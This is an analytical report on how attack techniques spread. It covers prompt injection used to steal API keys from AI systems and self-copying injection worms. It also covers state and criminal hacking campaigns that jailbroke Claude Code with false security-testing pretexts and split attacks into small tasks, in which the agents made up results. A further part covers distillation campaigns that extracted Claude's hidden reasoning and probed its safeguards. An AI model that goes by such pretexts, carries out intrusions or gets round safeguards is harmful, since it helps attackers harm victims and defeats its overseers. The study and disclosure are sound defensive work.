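His first target there was an AI vendor with an automated system for testing AI in a sandbox, a supposedly isolated environment. He put malicious instructions into material the system processed, and it handed over the credentials it held, including the vendor's API keys for several companies' models. He immediately switched to these keys and used them for further attacks on the vendor and on unrelated targets.

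He then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, making small changes for each target to a route that had already worked. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these attempts succeeded. His stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and all failed.

One actor reused the technique against more than seven companies a day, the fastest documented reuse of an injection technique. The rate measures how quickly someone can move a technique he already has to new targets, not how quickly others learn it. AI agents did much of his scanning and testing, which probably explains much of the speed. AI companies also tend to build their systems from similar parts, which made reuse easier.

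Anthropic saw several other criminals use injections in a similar way, to steal API keys from services built on LiteLLM, a program that connects one application to many companies' models. Anthropic lists injection against such systems among the ordinary methods of opportunistic attackers. Whether these attackers learned it from one another is unknown. They may have thought of it independently, since a thief who knows that an AI system holds API keys might well try asking it for them.

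The web studies would have missed these attacks, because the attackers sent their instructions to particular companies' systems and didn't leave them on public pages. Injections on the web can therefore be mostly crude, as the scans found, while the profitable ones are elsewhere.

### Instructions that copy themselves

Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an e-mail assistant able to read and send messages could pass an injected instruction on to other people's assistants. Researchers later built a worm, Morris II, that spread this way between e-mail assistants in tests.

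Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, describes a more recent demonstration in which Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word file that Microsoft's Copilot might use as source material. While drafting a new document, Copilot could follow the instructions and also copy them into it, so that the new document could spread them without the original file. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, explains that the hidden text was tiny and white on a white background, and that Copilot discards size and colour before reading.

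No injected instruction is publicly known to have copied itself from agent to agent outside such experiments. The rogue Cline update put an AI agent on thousands of computers, but the injected text stayed in one bug report. The thousands of matching instructions on websites don't appear to be a worm either, because the sites' own operators put most of them there.

A worm like Måløy's would also spread more slowly than WannaCry, because someone has to choose an infected document as a source each time. Agents that read and answer each other's messages without supervision would remove that delay, and tens of thousands of OpenClaw agents are already connected to one another. The worm would still stop spreading unless each infected agent infected more than one other on average. At the success rates Khodayari and colleagues measured for ordinary web injections, each infected agent would have to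 reach about sixty others to do that.

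## AI-run hacking, from a state-linked group to criminals

GTG-50020 used AI agents heavily, much like an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. At least one criminal had been doing much the same thing before the spies did, so the technique may not have passed from government hackers to criminals, even though the order of these cases suggests it did.

### The operation disclosed in November 2025

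Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

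The group had built a framework, a program that split each attack into small jobs and assigned them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An operator started an attack by entering a target. The agents could use ordinary open-source hacking tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. They mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. They also kept records, so an attack could continue over several days or pass to another operator.

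People approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw or choosing which data to take. Anthropic puts this at perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. Judging by the number, speed and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. (The company's summary at first mentioned thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.)

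Claude also made things up. It sometimes claimed to have found passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

### Doubts about the report

Several security experts were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as server addresses) that help other defenders recognise an attacker. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had stepped in. heise online's *Autonomous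 AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt".

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He thought the work Claude did would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. But he conceded that people had to build the framework, which he called the hardest part, and review Claude's findings before it went on to the next step. The 80 to 90% figure therefore seems to cover only the attacks, and Claude's share of the whole project, including preparation, would be lower.

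TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else can. He may be right that the group had no special power over Claude. Other attackers got similar cooperation by telling similar stories, so that cooperation was probably easier to get than he assumed.

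GTG-1002's choice of an American model wasn't unusual. Google Threat Intelligence Group has described several China-based groups that used Gemini for hacking, one of them on several days a week. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, nevertheless thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could use a private one, and suggested that they wanted to be seen.

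Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise. Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded the report, though it gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

### The pretext and the framework

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so GTG-1002 also needed a jailbreak. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. The framework also split the attack into small pieces, so each request looked like routine technical work. This deception was the attack on the model, which the operators then used as a tool to break into other organisations.

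The pretext and the framework can spread separately. Pretexts are easy to reinvent, but a framework takes skilled programming, unless somebody has published one.

Variants of the pretext are common, so the framework is the better thing to trace. The China-linked group APT31 posed as a security researcher trying out a hacking tool when it prompted Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group later saw another group, UNC2814, tell Gemini to act as a senior security auditor.

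### A criminal who came earlier

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and demand money to keep it private. This actor, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, may have hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

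GTG-2002 kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code reads automatically. The file contained preferred attack methods and a cover story about authorised security testing for companies with support contracts. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped break into networks, decided which data to take and used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand.

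Whether GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 used the same method depends on the definition. If the method is having an AI agent carry out break-ins under a false pretext, GTG-2002, a criminal, used it first. If it also requires a framework that runs most of the attack with only occasional human approval, GTG-1002, the Chinese group, has the earliest known case. Anthropic considers GTG-1002's later operation an escalation because people were still closely directing GTG-2002's attacks.

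### Three later campaigns

The September 2026 statement by Anthropic that GTG-1002's way of working had reached every class of actor it investigated covers a wide range of operations, including these three:

| | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 | GTG-50014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Russian spies, whom Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard | Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha in Hunan province | Suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters |
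| Main aim | Intelligence on Ukraine, its allies and drone makers | New exploits and intelligence on foreign governments | Data to sell or hold to ransom |
| Known scale | More than 20 organisations targeted | About 50 organisations targeted | Many victims, including about 200 customers of one software provider |
| Distinctive use of agents | Rebuilding malware after security products detected it | Searching for unknown flaws around the clock | Finding and copying data in unfamiliar systems |

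In all three cases, agents carried out long series of steps while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. The attack methods were mostly familiar, such as phishing, using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched devices.

GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents changed the program and tested it again until none of the products detected it. After defenders published a way to detect a piece of malware, its owner used to need days or weeks of work to replace it. Anthropic warns that a capable attacker may now be able to do this faster than defenders can respond. The group's toolkit also included DarkSword, which it did not have to write itself.

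GTG-10007's agents examined the software of network devices, guessed where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab. One such process found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public material on military and political subjects on a fixed schedule. At least two of the operators were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but names no sponsor, so it is unclear whether the group is state-linked.

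GTG-50014 was several clusters of criminals, each of which seemed to have its own tools and workflows. One cluster copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies' accounts, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. Another intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The criminals often gave Claude a general goal and left it to make sense of systems that they may not have understood themselves. AI seems to have replaced some of the knowledge they needed as well as labor, though they weren't beginners, since they could already get working credentials.

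### An upper bound on the lag

The first known state-linked use dates from mid-September 2025, and Anthropic had seen criminals working this way by the end of August 2026. The lag between the two groups was therefore at most about 11.5 months. Anthropic doesn't date the ShinyHunters cases more precisely, but it places the hacktivist GTG-50029 in the spring of 2026. If this hacktivist counts as a criminal, the lag was at most about 8.5 months.

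| Later user | First known use | Time since mid-September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, if its method counts as the same | June 2025 | About −3 months |
| Russian spies | February 2026 | About 5 months |
| The hacktivist GTG-50029 | Spring 2026 | At most 8.5 months |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | At most 11.5 months |

The date for the Russian spies is when their "AI-augmented" operations began, according to Microsoft (2026). These operations may have been less automated at first.

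GTG-1002 may have been active before Anthropic detected it, which would make each lag longer. The negative lag for GTG-2002 is a bigger problem, because it would mean the method didn't start with a government.

### How the method reached other groups

Public attack frameworks are the best-documented way these techniques spread. One of them, PentAGI, provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself. Anthropic reports that GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used public frameworks like it, and that several of the operations it investigated ran on such frameworks or modified versions of them. Anthropic doesn't connect PentAGI with any of the three groups in the first table.

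Both spies and criminals have used another public tool, Hexstrike, which lets a model operate a collection of hacking programs. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that APT31 had told Gemini it was trying out Hexstrike, and that the makers of the criminal chatbot service Xanthorox had built it into their product. In May, Google described a suspected China-linked actor using Hexstrike and a second public framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. As with Babuk's leaked code, using the same public tool doesn't show that the spies and the criminals had any contact.

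Attackers could also have got the idea from Anthropic's November report, which explained the pretext, the splitting of tasks and the points at which people stepped in, but contained no working prompts or code. Anthropic's later cases all came after the report was published, so this is possible, but there is no public evidence that any of these attackers used it. They could also have found the idea elsewhere. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025, using ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

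GTG-2002 is the best evidence for independent reinvention, because it was using an agent for break-ins months before anyone had publicly described GTG-1002. Better models made reinvention easier. Anthropic says GTG-1002's operation relied on abilities that had barely existed a year earlier, such as carrying out a long series of actions with little human input. Once a commercial coding agent can do that, an attacker who already uses it for programming may well try it on a victim's network.

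Claude Code itself may explain some of the similarities. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and found that 80% had used Claude Code. The tool already lets users save standing instructions and run commands, so people who start with it are likely to end up with similar systems.

Anthropic says that its September cases were unconnected. If so, none of these groups taught another, though they may still have used the same public software. The evidence therefore suggests that some groups used public tools and others developed their methods independently, and there is no evidence that any of them copied GTG-1002 directly. It seems more likely that many attackers assembled similar systems from the same widely available parts, although Anthropic's statement that GTG-1002's operating model has "proliferated"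 suggests a single source. The 11.5 months would then be the time it took for criminals to be seen doing this, rather than the time the method took to spread.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Google's reports support only part of Anthropic's claim. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals, state-linked groups and hacktivists were increasingly interested in AI agents, but it had not yet seen the advertised autonomous capabilities in real use. Google would have seen little of GTG-1002's campaign, which ran on Claude.

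The May report includes the agent-run attacks with Hexstrike and Strix, but the suspected actor was again state-linked. Its main criminal case is a zero-day exploit that bypasses two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model to find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google found it first and may have prevented this. The criminals used AI to prepare an attack, not to run one. The report also covers PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to work out where to tap and swipe on a victim's phone, but doesn't identify what kind of actor made it.

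Microsoft investigated the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to GTG-20006. It calls the attackers Storm-2945 and considers them part of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft says AI supported a significant portion of these operations. Its published evidence for this is modest, mainly a data-stealing program whose detailed comments suggest an AI helped write it. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its account isn't fully independent.

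Microsoft reports that the program Storm-2945 used to control infected computers could give several operators their own accounts, which complicates Anthropic's argument that AI lets an individual do a team's work. Anthropic, too, refers to one Russian speaker as "one of the operators". GTG-20006 may therefore have been a well-staffed group that became faster, which is less surprising than a lone hacker gaining a spy agency's abilities.

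Even on Claude, most malicious users were not running whole attacks through agents. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, only 54 (6.5%) had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which an agent running a whole attack would usually have to do. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malware, which is closer to the programming help that Hughes and colleagues found people discussing on crime forums. Guru and colleagues also scored each account on how much AI added to the danger it posed. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026, though better detection may explain part of the increase. The accounts aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose those with enough detail to analyse.

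## Copying rival models' reasoning

While hackers used Claude to break into other organisations, several AI companies allegedly used it to improve their own models. By September 2026, Anthropic and the US government had between them accused eight Chinese companies of copying American models without permission. The copying technique began as academic research.

### Origins

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, that outsiders could copy models they could only query over the internet, including models hosted by Amazon. For the simplest models, this took only school algebra. Suppose a bank's model takes 20 numbers about a loan applicant, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the total into a probability p that the applicant will repay. Anyone who sees p can work back to the total:

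ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

Each query gives one equation with the same 21 unknowns: the 20 weights (w) and the constant (b). After 21 suitably different queries, the outsider can solve for all 21 and copy the model exactly.

A large language model has billions of parameters, far too many to recover this way, so people who want to copy one imitate its behaviour instead. Stanford researchers showed how cheap this could be with Alpaca, a chatbot they released in March 2023. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions and answers, starting from 175 examples written by people, and trained a small Meta model on the results. They paid OpenAI less than $500 and spent less than $100 on computing for the training. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times, though mostly on short tasks that wouldn't have revealed large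 differences in ability.

Less than three weeks after Alpaca's release, another academic group released Vicuna, which it had trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, and credited Alpaca as an inspiration. The US government dates DeepSeek's copying of American models to late 2024. If that is right, a company was doing this covertly within about 20 months of Alpaca. Others may have started earlier without anyone noticing.

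### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

In distillation, a training program shows the student model a question and the teacher model's answer, then adjusts the student's parameters to make each word of that answer slightly more likely. After enough examples, the student's answers to new questions resemble the teacher's.

How much the student learns depends on what the text contains. Suppose a theatre sells 340 tickets, some at £10 and the rest at £15, and takes £4,100. How many £10 tickets did it sell? A student that sees only the answer, 200, learns little that would help it solve the same problem with other numbers. The working is more useful because it shows the method. If all 340 tickets had sold at £15, the theatre would have taken £5,100, which is £1,000 too much. Each £10 ticket lowers the total by £5, so there were 200.

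Leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, including plans, checks and abandoned attempts. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Gemini users typically see only a summary of it, and Anthropic also hides Claude's full reasoning. Much of the copying that companies have reported since early 2026 targeted this hidden text.

A copier can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts, then train the student to produce more of the kind that scored well. DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The grades can be useful even without explanations, so hiding the teacher's reasoning doesn't prevent this kind of copying.

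### The accusations

According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024. The dispute became public in January 2025, when DeepSeek's low-cost reasoning model R1 startled the industry. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's model to train its own, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*. OpenAI began raising concerns privately at about the same time.

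In a memo sent to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had hidden the source of their requests by sending them through other companies' routing services, and had written programs to collect the answers (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI linked most of the copying it saw to China and some to Russia.

The same day, Google reported finding more than 100,000 prompts from a campaign to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but it didn't name the attacker.

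Anthropic followed on 23 February with figures for three named companies. It had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. The timing of a third campaign fitted MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six companies. One of them, StepFun, does not appear in Anthropic's reports. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of the data it had obtained by copying. On 10 September, Anthropic published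 its second, longer report, which covers seven companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 used by the first three companies |
| Moonshot | Up to February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Up to February | Over 13 million | Part of the same 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
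| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July | Over 151 million | Two main pools, the first of nearly 5,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not published |
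| SenseTime | Not published | Not published | Bought transcripts from data vendors |

All the figures are Anthropic's. Those from its June letter to two US senators come from Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. Even if the later total includes every exchange counted in the letter, it contains another 122 million. If these all took place after 5 June, Alibaba's daily average rose from about 640,000 to 2.2 million, still below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic recorded. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

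Anthropic's count of DeepSeek's exchanges rose at least eightyfold between the two reports. Some of this increase may reflect better detection, and Anthropic didn't say how long a period the February count covered. The counts also include more than direct copying. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems.

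### Bans, new accounts and hidden reasoning

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies mostly went through resellers, some of which also use stolen keys. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found these resellers, known in China as transfer stations, operating openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. Some customers pay 70 to 90% less than the official price, according to Lawfare, partly because the resellers collect free sign-up credits in bulk and sell records of their customers' conversations to AI companies.

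A company that buys these records doesn't need access to Claude. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such records, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not MiniMax's, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it exists to collect conversations for training. MiniMax may also have wanted the income, but a reseller run only for income would have little reason to leave out its owner's models.

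Banning accounts one at a time does little against such suppliers. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. The US agencies say some operators' systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Anthropic now tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts so it can act against them all together. It can also demand proof of identity from users who seem to be reselling Claude or connecting from a country it doesn't serve.

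The companies adapted just as fast to new models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's first campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The hidden reasoning was harder to get. DeepSeek at first asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down. The result is plausible but may differ from what Claude actually wrote before answering. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before its answer, and used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models.

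Another company, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Even a safeguard that stopped 99.9% of 12,000 techniques would let 12 through.

Anthropic had Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving a coded reference to the reasoning and later getting Claude to turn it back into text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the earlier part of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. In September it was still adding defences against replaying saved references. Anthropic hasn't said when it discovered this method, so the delay between discovery and fix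 is unknown.

Zhipu's case shows that safeguards against misuse can also hinder copying. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable, using capture-the-flag challenges built from public records of software flaws. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. It was still able to copy similar skills from another American company's best model, and it used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Zhipu's staff chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

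Google has defences that can make a copied model worse, and the US agencies similarly suggest that providers subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. That secrecy could also make the method effective, because a copier who notices a ban can open new accounts, but one who doesn't notice altered answers may train on bad data for weeks.

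### Whether the companies learned from each other

The pool of fake accounts that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi shared is weak evidence of cooperation, since many unrelated customers use the same resellers.

Moonshot and DeepSeek both used the replay method, and one could have learned it from the other. In February, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had moved on to extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning, while DeepSeek was asking for imagined reasoning. In July, Anthropic observed DeepSeek using the replay method. This order would fit DeepSeek having learned it from Moonshot. However, Anthropic hasn't said whether Moonshot's earlier method was the same one, or when either company first used it, so any lag between them can't be measured.

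A reseller might also have supplied the method along with the accounts, but there is little published evidence for this. DeepSeek shared accounts with Alibaba and Xiaomi, but Anthropic doesn't report that either of them used the replay method to recover hidden reasoning. Anthropic reports that Moonshot used the method, but doesn't list Moonshot among the companies that shared those accounts. Anthropic published only a small sample of the techniques it saw, so companies that shared accounts may also have shared techniques that it didn't report.

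It seems at least as likely that the two companies found the technique independently as that one copied the other. Claude returns the coded reference with its answers, so an engineer looking for the hidden reasoning would have an obvious place to start. If two companies each test thousands of techniques against the same safeguard, they will probably find some of the same weaknesses. Identical wording or shared mistakes in their requests would point to copying. Anthropic may have seen such evidence, but it hasn't published any.

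Moonshot and DeepSeek also both secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. DeepSeek selected users who reached its models through other companies' coding tools. This second shared practice makes contact between the two companies somewhat more likely, but they might have thought of it separately too, because it gives the customer a strong answer and the company a training example based on a real task. Xiaomi also replayed its users' conversations to Claude, but apparently only for training.

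Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi planned for this when it offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period, because most of the copying began just as the extended trial was ending. The timing fits that suspicion, but companies often offer free trials just to attract users.

### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek didn't answer an inquiry made outside office hours (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*). Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters in June. None of the six companies in the US advisory responded to requests for comment about it.

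In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The most specific rebuttal came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic reply that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, the time between Fable's public release on 1 July and K3's launch.

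Xian's dates leave out the three days in June when Fable was available before its suspension. More importantly, fifteen days are too few to build a frontier model, but they might be enough to add a rival's answers in the final round of training a model that is already mostly built. The evidence for the accusation is mixed. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the US agencies accused Moonshot of copying 18 American models, including Fable 5. Anthropic's report, published two days later, mentions only one copying case involving Fable, apparently Zhipu's. Moonshot could have bought transcripts or used a route that Anthropic couldn't see.

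China's government rejects the accusations. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral and common technique, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to the country's own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

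Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, the former head of a SenseTime research institute, called Anthropic's complaint about Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian said this before Anthropic accused SenseTime too.

### Ordinary competition or theft

Critics outside China objected too, accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy after its February post because it had trained Claude on text taken from the internet (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic had also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over books it had downloaded illegally. Lichtenberg (2026) places the dispute within a longer debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

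Anthropic uses distillation on its own models and objects only to large-scale, covert copying without permission, usually through fake accounts. 林 reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, made a similar distinction in July, defending distillation as a way of learning but saying companies should answer for breaches of privacy or contract. The Chinese government's defence of distillation as a technique therefore leaves the accusations of fraud largely unanswered. Critics of Anthropic's training data may have a good copyright argument, but it is irrelevant to whether Moonshot passed customers' files to Claude without telling them.

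The law gives Anthropic limited help. Several experts quoted by Shen pointed out that copyright doesn't protect an AI model's answers, and Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

Toner (2026) took a middle position in testimony to the US Senate. She accepted that distillation was a real concern, but pointed out that Chinese companies could also obtain American AI secrets through hacking and insiders. Some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive or take resources away from countering these other threats. She recommended measures that also help against other misuse, such as sharing intelligence about attackers.

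### How much the copying helps

In April, Kratsios said that copying allowed foreign companies to release models that only appear to match American ones, at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Anthropic, however, says that in its own research, distillation greatly improved a model's coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It hasn't published the size of the improvement.

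The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company benefits, because companies can collect far more text than they use, and many exchanges may be repetitive. A better test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the results.

Their behaviour suggests that they found the copying useful. Alibaba would hardly have sent up to 3 million requests a day, and moved to new accounts after a ban, if it considered the copying worthless. But this doesn't prove the US agencies' claim that the copying was the core of its work. A company with good researchers and its own training data might use Claude's answers just to save a few months. 林 adds that judging how dependent Moonshot and DeepSeek were would require knowing what share of their customers'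 requests they relayed, and how much the copied data improved their models.

### Criminals and intelligence services

No criminal group or intelligence service is publicly known to have copied a leading model to train its own. Google attributed the attempts it saw in 2025 to companies and researchers, and OpenAI, according to reports of its memo, did not identify who was behind the Russian activity. Criminals do take part as suppliers, since resellers use stolen cards and keys to sell companies access to Claude.

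Most criminals would gain little from training a copy themselves. They would need powerful computers and skilled staff, whereas they can rent a jailbroken model or download an open-weight one. If a company releases its copied model openly, anyone can use it without collecting the rival model's answers.

Government involvement in the companies' campaigns is less clear. The advisory says the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", and CyberScoop says Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. Neither statement is enough to classify the companies as state-linked groups.

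Some government users also reached Claude through the relays without knowing it. One person, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of an individual, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude. DeepSeek relayed requests involving data from a Russian defence agency. These users got Claude's help with tasks but didn't copy the model.

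### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic wrote in February that copied models were unlikely to keep its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer. OpenAI wrote more cautiously in its memo that they are often lost. Neither company has published a test of the copied models to support these claims, but they are plausible given how distillation works.

Some of Claude's protection comes from separate classifiers. A student model trained on Claude's answers can't learn these by imitation, so the company releasing it would have to build its own. Claude's trained refusals could partly carry over, but only if the company kept examples of them in the training data. A company collecting solutions to programming problems would see few refusals and would probably discard those it did see.

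Removing dangerous subjects from a frontier model's answers may not be enough to make a model trained on them safe. Anthropic found that such a model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the answers contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning is useful for almost any task. Experiments by Angell and colleagues suggested that a copied model may also help people develop jailbreaks for the original.

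## How the speeds compare, and what sets them

Distillation took about 20 months to spread from a university project to covert use by a company, while DarkSword took about three days to spread from a public leak to a new group of hackers. The table compares these lags with those of the other cases. A dash means a lag doesn't apply, for example because all the known users belonged to one class of actor. For leaked tools, first use means the first use by someone outside the groups that already had the tool.

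| What spread | Main route | First-use lag | Cross-group lag | Fix lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoublePulsar backdoor | Probably rebuilt from a recorded attack | −379 days | – | About 6 months, for one flaw in the tool that delivered it | Good on dates, weak on route |
| EternalBlue exploit | Public leak | 18 days at most | Unknown | Unknown; the patch came 31 days before the leak | Good |
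| Coruna iPhone kit | Unknown, possibly resale | – | About 10 months, surveillance customer to criminals | Unknown | Order of sightings only |
| DarkSword iPhone kit | Private supplier, then public leak | About 3 days | 6 months or more, spies to criminals | 2 to 3 months | Fair; weak source for the leak date |
| Zeus source code | Leak | Unknown | – | Unknown | Weak |
| Mirai source code | Posted by one of its creators | 14 to 21 days | – | Unknown | Very good |
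| Babuk source code | Posted by a group member | Some months | – | Unknown; a free decryption tool came after 2 months | Fair |
| LockBit builder | Leak | Almost none | – | Unknown | Fair |
| Hobbyists' jailbreak prompts | Forums and chat groups | 4 months at most | 4 months at most, hobbyists to criminal sellers | Unknown; 5 to 10 months in public before an effective defense | Good on sharing, weak on misuse |
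| Amazon's Fable 5 technique | Private report | No known misuse | No known misuse | 19 to 22 days | Good, but mostly from the developer |
| Pliny's July jailbreak | Withheld | No known misuse | No known misuse | Unknown | Unconfirmed claim |
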